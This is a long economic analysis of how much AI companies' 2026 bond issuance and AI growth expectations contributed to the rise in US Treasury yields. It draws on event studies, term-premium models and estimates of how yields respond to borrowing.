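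Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts from as many as 89 countries. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. Their data cover changes in growth of about a percentage point, so they can't confirm that the formula would hold for the much larger change the paper considers.

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) uses a small model of the economy to estimate how the Federal Reserve should respond if productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year for ten years. The Fed should raise its rate by about 50 basis points if everyone expects the extra growth from the start, but cut it by about 75 if the growth surprises people every year. Costs and inflation fall by a similar amount in both cases, but people who expect the boom try to spend their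 future income before the economy can produce the goods. The 125-point difference is therefore a rough measure of how much expectations affect the natural rate. The model contains no investment, so this effect comes entirely from saving.

Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee had presented the argument in May. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise," he said, according to Kitco (2026). Chris Waller, a Fed governor on the same panel, doubted that people would spend so much in advance, because many are slow to change their habits and others have no savings and can't borrow. The Chicago Fed added both features to the model, with about a third of households living from one pay cheque to the next, and rates still rose. These checks better support the claim that rates rise than any estimate of how much.

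More basically, McKay doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. But rising share prices can lead households that own shares to spend more, even if they haven't read any forecasts. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026, and McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. That would add between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. The personal saving rate is also close to its historical low, which fits this account better than one in which worried workers are saving more.

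In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve governor, Barr (2026), gave both the investment boom and lower saving as reasons to expect upward pressure on rates.

### Evidence that AI news lowers yields

The best-known study of how bond markets react to AI, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), found that long-term US Treasury yields fell rather than rose around major model releases. It covered 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

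Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward or pushed back their median date for the arrival of general AI. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, while the changes around the other 13 were too small to distinguish from chance. The overall result is statistically stronger for the 15 trading days on either side of a release than for 30, and it holds when any single release is removed.

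If the Ramsey rule held, these falls would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It seems implausible that better AI made investors so much more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large, and discuss three other explanations.

AI could raise growth without raising interest rates if the gains go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate still falls to nearly zero. But in Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), one-year rates rose to between 10% and 16% because households competed to own the wealth that would give them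 a share of AI's income. Maresca got opposite results by changing who gains from AI and how, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of these models.

Another explanation is that AI may enrich people who save a lot. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2025), AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, whose desire to save grows with their wealth. The long-run real interest rate equals the owners' impatience divided by one plus a term that rises with their wealth. If impatience is 4% and that term grows from 0.25 to 0.6, the rate falls from 3.2% to 2.5%. During the build-out, however, investment demand pushes the rate up. The model is therefore consistent with higher rates in 2026 and lower ones in the 2030s, and a 30-year yield would average the two.

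Kung, Lustig and Paron offer the remaining explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that faster growth makes federal debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points. That is a very large effect for such a small change, and it requires investors to believe that Congress won't spend the extra revenue or cut taxes. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

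Andrews and Farboodi report that in Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Who profits may explain the difference, since open models spread the gains more widely, but the finding doesn't establish this.

PIMCO concludes from this research that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, as people save more out of caution and the fiscal outlook improves. That is a bold inference for 2026, because the 30 releases all came before the year's record borrowing and most of its rise in yields. Investors also learn from a new model what AI can do, not how many data centres a company will build next year. Good news about AI could lower yields by a few basis points at a time while spending on AI raised them by more.

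### How to tell the accounts apart

Inflation-linked Treasuries help separate some of these effects. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real yield. The difference between an ordinary Treasury yield and the real yield at the same maturity, called breakeven inflation, is a measure of expected inflation. The accounts have different implications for these yields and for the term premium.

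| Account | Real yields | Term premium | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment exceeds the supply of saving | Up, through higher expected short-term rates | Little change | Up if the Federal Reserve is slow to respond, otherwise little change |
| Expected growth reduces saving | Up, mainly for the years when people expect the growth | Little change | Down if the Federal Reserve responds early, up if it waits |
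| Long bonds add interest-rate risk | Up, mainly at long maturities | Up | Little change |
| AI enriches people who save a lot | Down in the long run | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Growth improves the federal budget | Down | Down | Down |

A rise in real yields would count against the last two accounts but wouldn't help tell the first three apart. The term premium is more useful for telling them apart, although it could also rise under the first account if investors became less sure how long the boom would last. Breakeven inflation is an imperfect measure too, because it includes a premium for inflation risk and is affected by inflation-linked bonds being harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries.

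Companies usually reveal their spending plans in quarterly results, before they sell bonds to pay for them. By the day of a bond sale, yields should already reflect the planned investment and any growth investors expect from it. A jump in yields that day, like the one AMRO measured, is therefore better evidence for the duration account, unless the sale is so large that investors conclude the company will spend more than it had said.

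Slower movements are more ambiguous. According to Pound Sterling Live, Lloyds Bank finds that over 20 days or more, changes in hyperscalers' spreads tend to come before changes in the five-year real rate that markets expect five years ahead. Lloyds takes this as a sign that AI companies' demand for capital increasingly influences long-term rates. But corporate bond investors may react sooner to news that affects both markets. The investment account would be tested more cleanly if a company announced a large increase in spending and said it would pay with cash or new shares. If real yields rose on that news, the supply of bonds couldn't be the reason.

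## What happens to Treasury yields when a large bond sale is announced

A single day is easier to study than a whole year, because fewer things happen in it. An event study uses this to estimate the effect of one kind of news. To apply it to hyperscalers' bonds, an economist averages the change in the 10-year Treasury yield on days when one of the companies announced a sale, averages the change on all other days, and subtracts. If yields rose by 0.1 basis points on an ordinary day and by 3.9 on an announcement day, the estimated effect is 3.8. Economists usually write the comparison as a regression:

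change in yield = *a* + *b* × *D* + everything else

*D* is 1 on announcement days and 0 on other days. The average change on an ordinary day is *a*, and the extra change on an announcement day is *b*.

The method works without explaining why yields rose in 2026. Oil prices and speeches by Federal Reserve officials also move yields, but if they are no more likely to do so on announcement days than on other days, their effects roughly cancel out over a large enough sample. *b* measures the whole effect of the sale only if investors first learn of it on the announcement day and the company didn't choose that day because of what markets were doing. The second condition is probably hard to meet, since a company about to borrow $25 billion has good reason to watch markets when it picks the day.

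### AMRO's results

Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia carried out the AMRO analysis, which covers January 2023 to October 2026 and the five usual hyperscalers. According to Newsroom America, they studied 14 new bond issues and left out four other announcements. Two of the four came on the same day as major economic data, which could have moved yields on their own. The other two were exchanges, in which Microsoft gave investors new bonds for old ones.

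An exchange normally raises no new money, so leaving it out of a study of borrowing makes sense. But an exchange that replaces short bonds with long ones still adds interest-rate risk, without funding any data centres. If Microsoft's exchanges lengthened its debt, they would have been a tiny but useful test of the duration account on its own.

The 10-year yield rose 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, a statistically significant difference. Lu and Xia split the yield in two ways. In the first, real yields rose by about 3.1 basis points more than on other days, while breakeven inflation did not change significantly. In the second, the term premium rose by about 2.5 basis points, while the short-term rates that investors expected did not change significantly.

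Lu and Xia conclude that the bonds affect yields mainly through the supply of duration and investment. The higher term premium suggests that investors want more compensation for holding long bonds, and the higher real yield may reflect how much investment they expect the AI boom to need. Lu and Xia find little support for an effect through inflation and monetary policy.

The duration account is better supported than the investment account. Both splits divide the same 3.8-basis-point rise, so the increase in real yields isn't separate evidence. Higher compensation for interest-rate risk also raises real yields. If the full 2.5-point increase in that compensation went into real yields, it would account for all but 0.6 points of their 3.1-point rise. The investment account also works largely through expected short-term rates, which didn't change significantly.

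If the components sum to the total, expected short-term rates contributed about 1.3 basis points, or a third of it. That contribution is not statistically significant, but a sample of 14 deals is too small to show whether it is real or due to chance.

Lu and Xia also looked at settlement days, when buyers pay for their bonds, usually several days after the sale. Treasury yields barely moved on those days. This is weak evidence against Yardeni's version of the argument, in which investors move money from Treasuries to corporate bonds, because that money changes hands at settlement. But yields could have risen earlier, since funds can sell Treasuries before they need the cash, and traders who expect those sales can lower their prices as soon as they hear of the deal.

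### How much fourteen deals can establish

Suppose the 10-year yield typically moves up or down by 6 basis points a day (the standard deviation of its daily changes). The average of 14 such days has a standard error of 6 ÷ √14, or 1.6 basis points. Two standard errors on either side of Lu and Xia's estimate of 3.8 basis points gives a range of 0.6 to 7.0. The effect is probably above zero, as they found, but it could be a small fraction of their estimate or nearly twice as large.

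One unusual day could also account for much of the result. If yields rose by 15 basis points on one of the 14 days because of unrelated news, the average for the other 13 would be 2.9 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi dropped each event in turn when they studied AI model releases. Doing the same with the bond deals would be more useful, because there are half as many of them.

The deals also cluster in time. IESE Business School reports that about $90 billion of the hyperscalers' 2025 issuance came late in the year. Most of the large deals therefore fall in the last year or so of AMRO's sample, while many of the ordinary days fall in 2023 and 2024, before the borrowing boom. If yields were generally rising when the companies sold their bonds, the average rise would be larger on announcement days than on ordinary days even if the announcements had no effect.

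This bias is small. Between 10 March and 24 September 2026, the 10-year yield rose by about 100 basis points over about 137 trading days, or roughly 0.75 basis points a day. Even if all 14 deals had fallen in that period, the general rise would explain less than a quarter of the 3.8 basis points.

### Choosing a good day to borrow

The companies' choice of day is a more serious problem. A company that wants to sell bonds cheaply waits for a calm, optimistic market. On such days investors often move from safe assets into shares, so Treasury prices fall and yields rise. An event study would then treat the bond sale as the cause of a rise in yields that had helped to prompt the sale. Splitting yields into term premium and expected rates doesn't solve this problem, because investors who feel less need for a safe asset may also demand a higher term premium for holding Treasuries.

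The record day for corporate bond sales, Tuesday 10 March 2026, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a rise in yields. According to Ma, President Trump had hinted that the Iran war might end soon, which briefly calmed markets and set off a rush to borrow. Sales that day totaled $65 billion, beating the previous record of $52 billion from 2013. Amazon had told investors to expect a sale of $25 billion to $30 billion, but it received about $123 billion in orders and sold $37 billion. The 10-year yield rose by as much as 6 basis points that day, and Deutsche Bank's analysts partly blamed the bond sales.

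Deutsche Bank's comment is reasonable, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many of the 6 basis points came from the bond sales, and Trump's hint could have moved yields in either direction. Less fear of war reduces demand for safe assets, which raises Treasury yields, but it also lowers oil prices and inflation, which reduces yields. Yields had risen since the war began because investors expected more inflation, so the hint should probably have lowered them. In that case, the bond sales may have added more than 6 basis points. But the calm was brief, and if traders stopped believing the hint during the day, yields could have climbed back even without Amazon's borrowing.

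The 6-basis-point rise was also measured at the day's peak, and on almost any day yields close below their peak.

Other companies also sold at least $28 billion of bonds that Tuesday, more than two-fifths of the total. A good day for Amazon to sell bonds is also a good day for drug companies and banks, so if other announcement days were at all similar, AMRO's figure of 3.8 basis points includes some of the effect of bonds unrelated to AI. Lu and Xia exclude days with major data releases, but that doesn't remove the effect of other companies' bonds and wouldn't remove that of an unscheduled remark by the president.

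A sale of $65 billion in new bonds can affect prices even though more than $1 trillion of Treasuries changes hands every day. Most of that trading passes existing bonds between investors, while a new bond increases the total that investors as a group have to hold.

Several comparisons could separate the effect of the bonds from the effect of the day:

- If supply is responsible, a $37 billion sale should raise yields more than a $15 billion sale. A company's preference for calm markets gives less reason to expect this, although very good days may also attract larger sales.
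- Large sales by drug companies or banks should raise Treasury yields too, if their bonds are as long. This wouldn't rule out the calm-day explanation, but it would show whether there is anything special about AI companies.
- Hyperscalers' sales in euros or sterling bring similar news about investment but hardly any dollar duration. If Treasury yields rose as much on those days, the duration account would be in trouble.
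- Prices recorded minute by minute would show whether the yield rose after the announcement or had already been rising that morning.

These need only public data, apart from the minute-by-minute prices, which are expensive. But each of the first three splits an already small sample.

### Sales that investors already expected

Anticipation works in the other direction. If investors were already sure that Meta would sell $25 billion of bonds on Tuesday, Treasury yields would have adjusted before Tuesday, and an event study would find nothing. In general:

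effect on the day = full effect × (1 − probability investors had given to the sale)

Lu and Xia note that the estimate may understate the full response because investors often anticipate large deals. If investors had thought each sale 50% likely, an effect of 3.8 basis points on the day would imply a full effect of 7.6. Rate locks may further reduce the measured effect, because the banks that provide them buy Treasuries back on the day of the sale.

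It is unclear how much of this borrowing investors anticipate. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists complain that AI issuance is "poorly telegraphed". Amazon's March sale was at least $7 billion larger than the company's guidance, so it partly surprised even investors who had heard that guidance. An event study captures more of the effect on yields when investors have less warning.

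Anticipation also makes it harder to scale up the 3.8 basis points. Suppose investors already expect Amazon to borrow $60 billion during the year. When it announces a $25 billion sale, they learn mainly that the borrowing will happen now instead of in October. The total they will eventually have to hold is the same, so any lasting effect on yields should have come earlier, when Amazon published its spending plans. If the sales were well anticipated, the 3.8 basis points may therefore miss most of the lasting effect and mainly reflect the temporary strain of placing a lot of bonds at once.

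### Whether the effect lasts

If each of the 14 deals permanently raised the 10-year yield by 3.8 basis points, together they added about 53 basis points. If each effect faded within days, they added close to nothing. AMRO's result is consistent with both possibilities because it measures only the change on the day.

The 53 basis points cover almost four years, so they aren't directly comparable with the rise in yields during 2026. If half of the deals took place in 2026, that year's share would be about 27 basis points. Using the range of 0.6 to 7.0 basis points worked out above for the average effect, 14 permanent effects would add up to between 8 and 98 basis points.

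Between "for good" and "within days" there is a lot of room. Suppose seven deals come 25 trading days apart, each raises the yield by 3.8 basis points, and the effect then decays at a steady rate. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the effect to disappear. This is what would remain 25 trading days after the last deal:

| Half-life of each effect | Amount still in the 10-year yield |
|---|---|
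| 5 trading days (a week) | 0.1 basis points |
| 25 trading days (five weeks) | 3.8 |
| 125 trading days (six months) | 16 |
| No decay | 27 |

An effect with a half-life of a few weeks would matter to someone who had to sell Treasuries that month, but it would hardly change what the government pays to borrow over a year.

The effect on yields will probably fade somewhat. Dealers buy back the Treasuries they sold as hedges. Investors who missed the change at first may notice a few days later that Treasuries have become cheaper, and buy some. Other companies may postpone their own long bonds until the market has recovered. But somebody has to bear the new bonds' interest-rate risk for many years, so the duration account implies that part of the effect should last, though not how much.

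Lu and Xia say that the effect of any single deal is modest, and they cite recent research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that it is also short-lived. This favours the upper rows of the table, though "short-lived" could mean two days or two months, and the table shows how much that difference matters. Researchers may find a short-lived effect because yields return to where they would have been without the sale. But they may also find one because yields move so much for other reasons that they can no longer distinguish the effect from zero, even if it persists.

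### Why persistence is hard to measure

Researchers could measure persistence by following yields for several weeks after each sale, but cumulative yield changes can drift within days. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* adds up daily bond-market moves around AI model releases, starting 15 days before each release. For corporate bonds maturing in seven to ten years, the gap between releases of open and closed models had reached 6.8 basis points (p = 0.03) by the third day of the count, 13 days before the releases. Perhaps investors had early information, but chance is the likelier explanation, since a table covering this many days and maturities will contain some "significant" results by accident. The gap is almost twice the size of AMRO's whole effect.

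The estimate becomes less precise over longer periods. If daily changes in the yield are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, changes over 20 trading days have a standard deviation of 6 × √20, or about 27 basis points. Averaging over 14 deals reduces the standard error to 7.2. An effect of 3.8 basis points that lasted in full for those 20 days would then have a range of about −11 to +18, too wide to distinguish it from zero. For the effect to be two standard errors from zero, the usual standard, the sample would need around 200 deals. At the pace of AMRO's sample, the five companies would take decades to make that many, and the 20-day windows after each sale couldn't overlap.

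A researcher could improve on this by removing the part of each yield change that is shared with other markets, for example by subtracting the same-day change in German government bond yields. That might cut the number of deals needed by half or more. But it would also remove some of the effect itself if investors sell German bonds when American ones become cheaper.

So the event study is good at detecting an immediate effect but can't show as well whether it lasts. Other evidence can at least narrow the possibilities.

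The 10-year yield rose 51 basis points between 27 February 2026, the last business day before the Iran war, and about the end of May. PIMCO attributes 38 of those basis points to expected short-term rates, which leaves about 13 for the term premium. If each large bond sale permanently raised the yield by 2.5 basis points, as AMRO estimates, five sales would account for nearly all of the 13. Amazon's March sale and a few others would add up to less than that, so PIMCO's figures don't rule out a lasting effect. But a lasting effect much larger than AMRO's estimate is unlikely unless something else was pushing the term premium down.

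The Treasury's own borrowing makes it harder to believe that the whole effect is permanent. A $25 billion hyperscaler deal, the size of Amazon's July sale, adds about $30 billion in ten-year equivalents at the Dallas Fed's ratio of 1.2. If that permanently raises the 10-year yield by 3.8 basis points, every $100 billion should raise it by almost 13. The Treasury sells roughly $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents a year, going by the Dallas Fed's estimate. Even if the ageing of existing debt offset two-thirds of this, the remaining $970 billion or so would push the yield up by more than 120 basis points every year. But the yield rose by less than 50 basis points in total between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025.

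The comparison isn't exact. Savings grow along with the debt and absorb some of the new supply, and yields may have been falling for other reasons. Still, it would be strange if investors demanded so much more compensation for Amazon's interest-rate risk than for the government's. More likely, much of the 3.8 basis points is temporary or comes from something else that happened on the same days. If a quarter of it were permanent, the 14 deals would have added about 13 basis points to the 10-year yield since 2023, with about 7 of those coming from the seven deals in 2026.

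## How much of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields AI borrowing explains

The 10-year Treasury yield rose 82 basis points, from 4.19% on 2 January 2026 to 5.01% on 4 December, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). If a quarter of the announcement-day effect were permanent, the hyperscalers' 2026 deals would account for about 7 basis points of that rise. This estimate depends on 14 days of trading and a guess about how much of the effect lasts. The timing of the rise, rival explanations for it, and the usual effect of borrowing on this scale provide checks on the estimate.

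### The path of yields in 2026

Yields fell at first, with the 10-year yield down to 4.03% on 23 February, according to YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026). The Iran war began a few days later, and by late May the yield had risen by about half a percentage point. During a sell-off that month it reached a 15-month high, and it was still 4.61% the next day, according to AllMind AI's *U.S. Treasury sell-off eases, traders eye highest 30-year yield since 1999*. The 30-year yield rose to its highest level since 2007.

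After a calmer June, yields climbed again. The 30-year yield reached 5.31% on 17 August (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). The 10-year yield rose from 4.64% on 25 August to 5% by 16 September, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. It went as high as 5.29% in early October (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb*, 2026), a level last seen in 2002. By late November it had dropped to 4.85% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration*, 2026), but it climbed back above 5% in the first days of December.

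The 30-year yield rose less over the year than the 10-year yield did:

| | Start of January | Late August | 3 December | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year yield | 4.19% | 4.64% | 5.07% | 88 basis points |
| 30-year yield | About 4.85% | 5.27% | 5.42% | About 57 basis points |
| Gap between them | About 66 basis points | About 63 | 35 | |

The August 10-year yield comes from 每日经济新闻's *美国国债收益率延续跌势，各期限债券日内下跌6至9个基点* (2026), and the August 30-year yield comes from FRED. The two readings are four days apart. The December figures come from 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). The January 30-year yield is calculated from TwentyFour Asset Management's statement that 5.25% was roughly 40 basis points above its level at the start of the year.

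This pattern fits poorly with the view that long corporate bonds drove the rise. According to the Dallas Fed note, extra duration supply should widen the gap between 10- and 30-year yields, but that gap hardly changed up to August and then nearly halved, in months when the hyperscalers sold many bonds. Two-year yields, which depend mostly on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, rose fastest, from 4.07% in May to 4.86% on 3 December. That is an increase of 79 basis points, compared with 47 for the 10-year yield.

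The Treasury's decision in August to buy back more of its long bonds may have held down the 30-year yield, but it is less likely to explain why the 2-year yield rose so much more than the 10-year. AI borrowing could still have raised yields somewhat at every maturity, but a larger part of the rise looks like a change in expectations about the Federal Reserve.

Goldman Sachs' trading desk argued in August that rates were "increasingly a supply problem", partly because short-term debt was doing better than long-term debt (Pound Sterling Live). That was a reasonable interpretation in August, but this pattern reversed over the following three months.

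### Expected rate rises, inflation and growth

The Federal Reserve's rate was about 3.89% in early December, the same as a year earlier, because the Fed had cut once in December 2025 and raised once in September 2026. But investors' expectations of where it would go next had changed. A year ago, the 2-year yield was 3.52%, based on figures in Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). That was below the Fed's rate, which suggests that investors expected cuts. The 2-year yield is now 4.79%, well above the Fed's rate. Investors had also fully priced in another quarter-point rise on 9 December, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

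A change of this size can raise the 10-year yield substantially, but the effect depends on how long investors expect it to last. If they expected short-term rates to be 127 basis points higher for two years and then return to their old path, the average expected rate over ten years would rise by only 25 basis points. They would have to expect the higher rates to last about four years for that average to rise by about 50 basis points.

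Oil is one reason to expect higher rates. The war raised energy prices, and consumer prices rose by 3.72% in the year to September. Yet ten-year breakeven inflation fell by 15 basis points over the past year, to 2.11%. The real yield rose by 105 basis points, more than the nominal yield did.

Jonathan Hill of Barclays noticed the same combination during the May sell-off. In a Reuters article of 3 June, he called it consistent with an AI investment boom that raises demand for capital now and eases inflation later. But the rise in real yields doesn't show that AI was responsible, because the combination is equally consistent with an oil shock and a central bank that investors trust. If investors believe that the Federal Reserve will raise rates until inflation comes back down, expected inflation over ten years doesn't change and the real yield rises.

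Breakeven inflation rates did not rise, which counts against the idea that investors have lost confidence in the Federal Reserve, a reason TwentyFour Asset Management gives for the higher term premium. Investors who thought the Fed would tolerate inflation should have demanded more compensation for it, which would have raised breakevens.

A strong economy leads investors to expect higher rates too, and yields are sensitive to news about it. On December 4, the government reported that jobs outside farming had fallen by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 85,000. That day the 2-year yield fell by 5 basis points, the 10-year by 4 and the 30-year by 3 (方, 2026, *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低*). The weak jobs report moved the 10-year yield about as much as AMRO thinks an average hyperscaler bond announcement does.

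Yardeni also prefers the growth explanation. In August, Yardeni QuickTakes listed the war, wider deficits, central banks' move towards higher rates, rising Japanese yields and competition for capital as reasons for the rise in yields, and attributed some of it to the economy's strength. Yardeni called interest rates "normal for longer" and expected the 10-year yield to stay between 4% and 5%, but it spent much of the autumn above that range. This suggests that he underestimated at least one of the factors he listed, but it doesn't refute the growth explanation, because growth may have been stronger than he expected.

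### Deficits and foreign buyers

Most bond investors would name the federal deficit as the first cause of higher yields. TwentyFour Asset Management puts deficits at well above 6% of GDP and sees no political will to reduce them, and Axios singles out the debt load from a longer list of causes. The debt probably does make yields higher, but it is harder to say whether it explains the 2026 increase, because the deficit was already about this large when the 10-year yield was 4.19%.

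Another year of heavy federal borrowing should raise interest rates by about 2 to 5 basis points. Outside investors hold about four-fifths of the $40 trillion federal debt, and the rest is money that parts of the government owe each other. The investors' holdings are close to 100% of GDP, which is about $32 trillion. A $2 trillion deficit adds 6.25% of GDP to them, but if GDP grows by 5% before adjusting for inflation, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by only about 1.2 percentage points. Economists usually find that each point raises interest rates by 2 to 4 basis points.

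Deficits can explain much more than this only if investors came to expect larger future deficits during the year. They had some reason to, since Yardeni QuickTakes expected the war to raise defence spending and President Trump wanted a Pentagon budget of $1.5 trillion. But neither TwentyFour nor Axios measures how much these expectations changed in 2026.

Weaker foreign demand fits the timing of the rise better. Japanese yields rose faster than those of any other developed country in 2026 because the Bank of Japan raised its rate to stop the yen from falling. This reduces demand for Treasuries in two ways. Japanese investors keep more of their money at home, as Karoui at PIMCO argued. Speculators who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy bonds elsewhere now pay more for those loans, and some sell the bonds to repay them. Foreign central banks and other official buyers also added very few Treasuries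 in the first months of the year.

Those sales and missing purchases affect the market like extra supply, because other investors have to hold the interest-rate risk instead. They should raise the term premium, just as AI bonds should. Any estimate that attributes the whole rise in the term premium to AI companies' borrowing therefore includes the effect of Japan's rate increases.

### Other countries' yields as a test

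Comparing yields across countries can help separate the causes of the rise. A war, an oil shock or a worldwide investment boom should push up yields in many countries, while heavy borrowing in dollar bonds by five American companies should push up American yields most.

Yields rose almost everywhere in the first eight months of 2026, which suggests that much of the American increase had causes that weren't specific to the United States. Later in the year the countries diverged. Between the May sell-off and 27 November, the British 10-year yield rose by only 8 basis points, from 5.115% (AllMind AI) to 5.195% (Dow Jones, *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise*, 2026), while the American yield rose by 31, from 4.61% to 4.92%.

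The difference of 23 basis points could reflect an American cause after May, and AI bonds are one possible cause. The Federal Reserve is another, since the American 2-year yield rose by 62 basis points over the same six months, from 4.07% to 4.69%, which is more than enough to account for the gap in the 10-year yield.

Britain is also an imperfect comparison, partly because its yields respond to its own budget and central bank. Alphabet and others also sell bonds in sterling and euros, and investors who find Treasuries cheap may sell British bonds to buy them. These links would spread the effect of AI borrowing to other countries, so the rise in yields would appear to have a global cause.

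### Expected rates and the term premium

These comparisons give only indirect evidence, so economists usually use a model to split the yield into expected short-term rates and a term premium. A typical model uses decades of data to estimate how short-term rates tended to move after different patterns of yields across maturities. It applies those estimates to today's yields to forecast the average short-term rate over the next ten years. The estimated term premium is the 10-year yield minus that forecast.

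The result depends heavily on how quickly short-term rates return to normal in the model. Suppose the Fed's rate is 3.9% and the 10-year yield is 5%. A model in which rates soon fall to 3% might forecast an average short-term rate of 3.3% over the decade, leaving a term premium of 1.7 points. A model in which the recent expectations of rate rises persist might forecast an average of 4.3%, leaving a premium of only 0.7 points. Both models would fit today's yields equally well.

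PIMCO attributed 38 basis points of the spring's 51-basis-point rise in Treasury yields to expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium, using a model by Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch that the San Francisco Fed publishes. PIMCO concluded that the rise in long-term yields "isn't really about AI".

The term premium plays a larger role in the later evidence. Vizer reports that, on the New York Fed's model, it added about 36 basis points over the year to late November, and attributes the other 54 points of a 90-point rise in the yield to expected rates. But the 90-point rise runs to 4 December, and subtracting 36 from it attributes to expected rates the whole increase of at least 9 basis points between late November and then. By late November, the yield had risen 74 to 81 basis points, so the term premium accounted for nearly half of the rise.

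| | PIMCO | Vizer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | San Francisco Fed | New York Fed |
| Period | 27 February to 27 May 2026 | Past year, to late November 2026 |
| Contribution of the term premium | 13 basis points | About 36 basis points |
| Share of the rise | 25% | 40% to nearly 50% |

Subtracting 13 from 36 basis points doesn't reliably show how much the term premium rose outside the spring, because the figures come from different models and the New York Fed's might have given a different figure for the spring as well. Term-premium estimates also differed in the Dallas Fed's test of swap spreads. The lowest and highest shares imply that the term premium accounts for about 20 to 40 of the 82 basis points that yields have risen since January.

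Any effect of AI borrowing through duration is part of those 20 to 40 points, which also include the effects of Japan, official foreign buyers, worries about deficits and the Treasury's own long bonds. The combined effect could be somewhat larger if something else was pushing the premium down. Even on the figures most favourable to it, the duration account can't explain most of the rise in yields.

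PIMCO goes a little too far in treating higher expected rates as an alternative to AI, because some of the 38 points may come from the AI boom's demand for workers and equipment. Those points would not come from the bonds, however, and PIMCO makes a good case on the narrower question of how the bonds affected yields up to May.

### A rough estimate from the amount borrowed

Another approach is to estimate the effect from how much a given amount of borrowing usually moves yields, without using the events of 2026. This means multiplying the interest-rate risk that AI companies added, as a percentage of GDP, by an estimate of how much yields respond to each percentage point.

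The amount could be any of three figures:

- **$250 billion in ten-year equivalents.** The hyperscalers had sold about $208 billion of dollar bonds by late November, and the Dallas Fed's ratio of 1.2 turns that into $250 billion.
- **$360 billion.** This is the Dallas Fed's own upper estimate for the year, based on $300 billion of bond sales by AI-related companies.
- **$560 billion.** This adds interest-rate swaps to the $360 billion, on the assumption that they continued at the $50 billion a quarter that market participants reported for the end of 2025.

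With GDP at $32 trillion, these come to 0.8%, 1.1% and 1.8% of GDP.

Research on government debt provides one set of estimates of how interest rates respond to borrowing. Edward Gamber and John Seliski, in a 2019 paper for the Congressional Budget Office, found that each percentage-point increase in the ratio of federal debt to GDP raises interest rates by 2 to 3 basis points in the long run. Thomas Laubach's *New Evidence on the Interest Rate Effects of Budget Deficits and Debt* (2009) found an increase of 3 to 4 basis points.

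The other set of estimates comes from central banks' bond purchases. When the Federal Reserve buys long-term bonds, it takes interest-rate risk away from investors, which is the reverse of what Amazon does when it sells them. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, reviewed the research in 2014 and concluded that $600 billion of purchases lowered the 10-year yield by about 15 to 25 basis points. The Fed bought that amount in 2010 and 2011, when it was roughly 4% of GDP, so his estimate implies that purchases worth 1% of GDP lowered the yield by about 4 to 6 basis points.

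Both sets of estimates measure debt in dollars, while the AI figures are in ten-year equivalents. The average dollar of government debt has a shorter maturity than a 10-year note. Assuming it carries about two-thirds as much interest-rate risk, we convert each estimated yield response to ten-year equivalents by dividing it by two-thirds. One percentage point of GDP in ten-year equivalents then moves the 10-year yield by 3 to 6 basis points according to the debt research, and by about 5.6 to 9.4 basis points according to the research on purchases.

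For the middle case, the calculation at the top of the range is 1.125 × 9.4, or about 11 basis points. The full results are:

| AI duration supply | Share of GDP | Rise in 10-year yield, from research on government debt | Rise in 10-year yield, from research on central-bank purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 0.8% | 2 to 5 basis points | 4 to 7 basis points |
| $360 billion | 1.1% | 3 to 7 | 6 to 11 |
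| $560 billion | 1.8% | 5 to 11 | 10 to 16 |

The estimates in the table range from 2 to 16 basis points, or about 2% to 20% of the rise in yields since January. Those in the middle row range from 3 to 11 basis points, or 4% to 13% of the rise. The event study's estimate of 7 basis points falls within both ranges, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods share almost no data.

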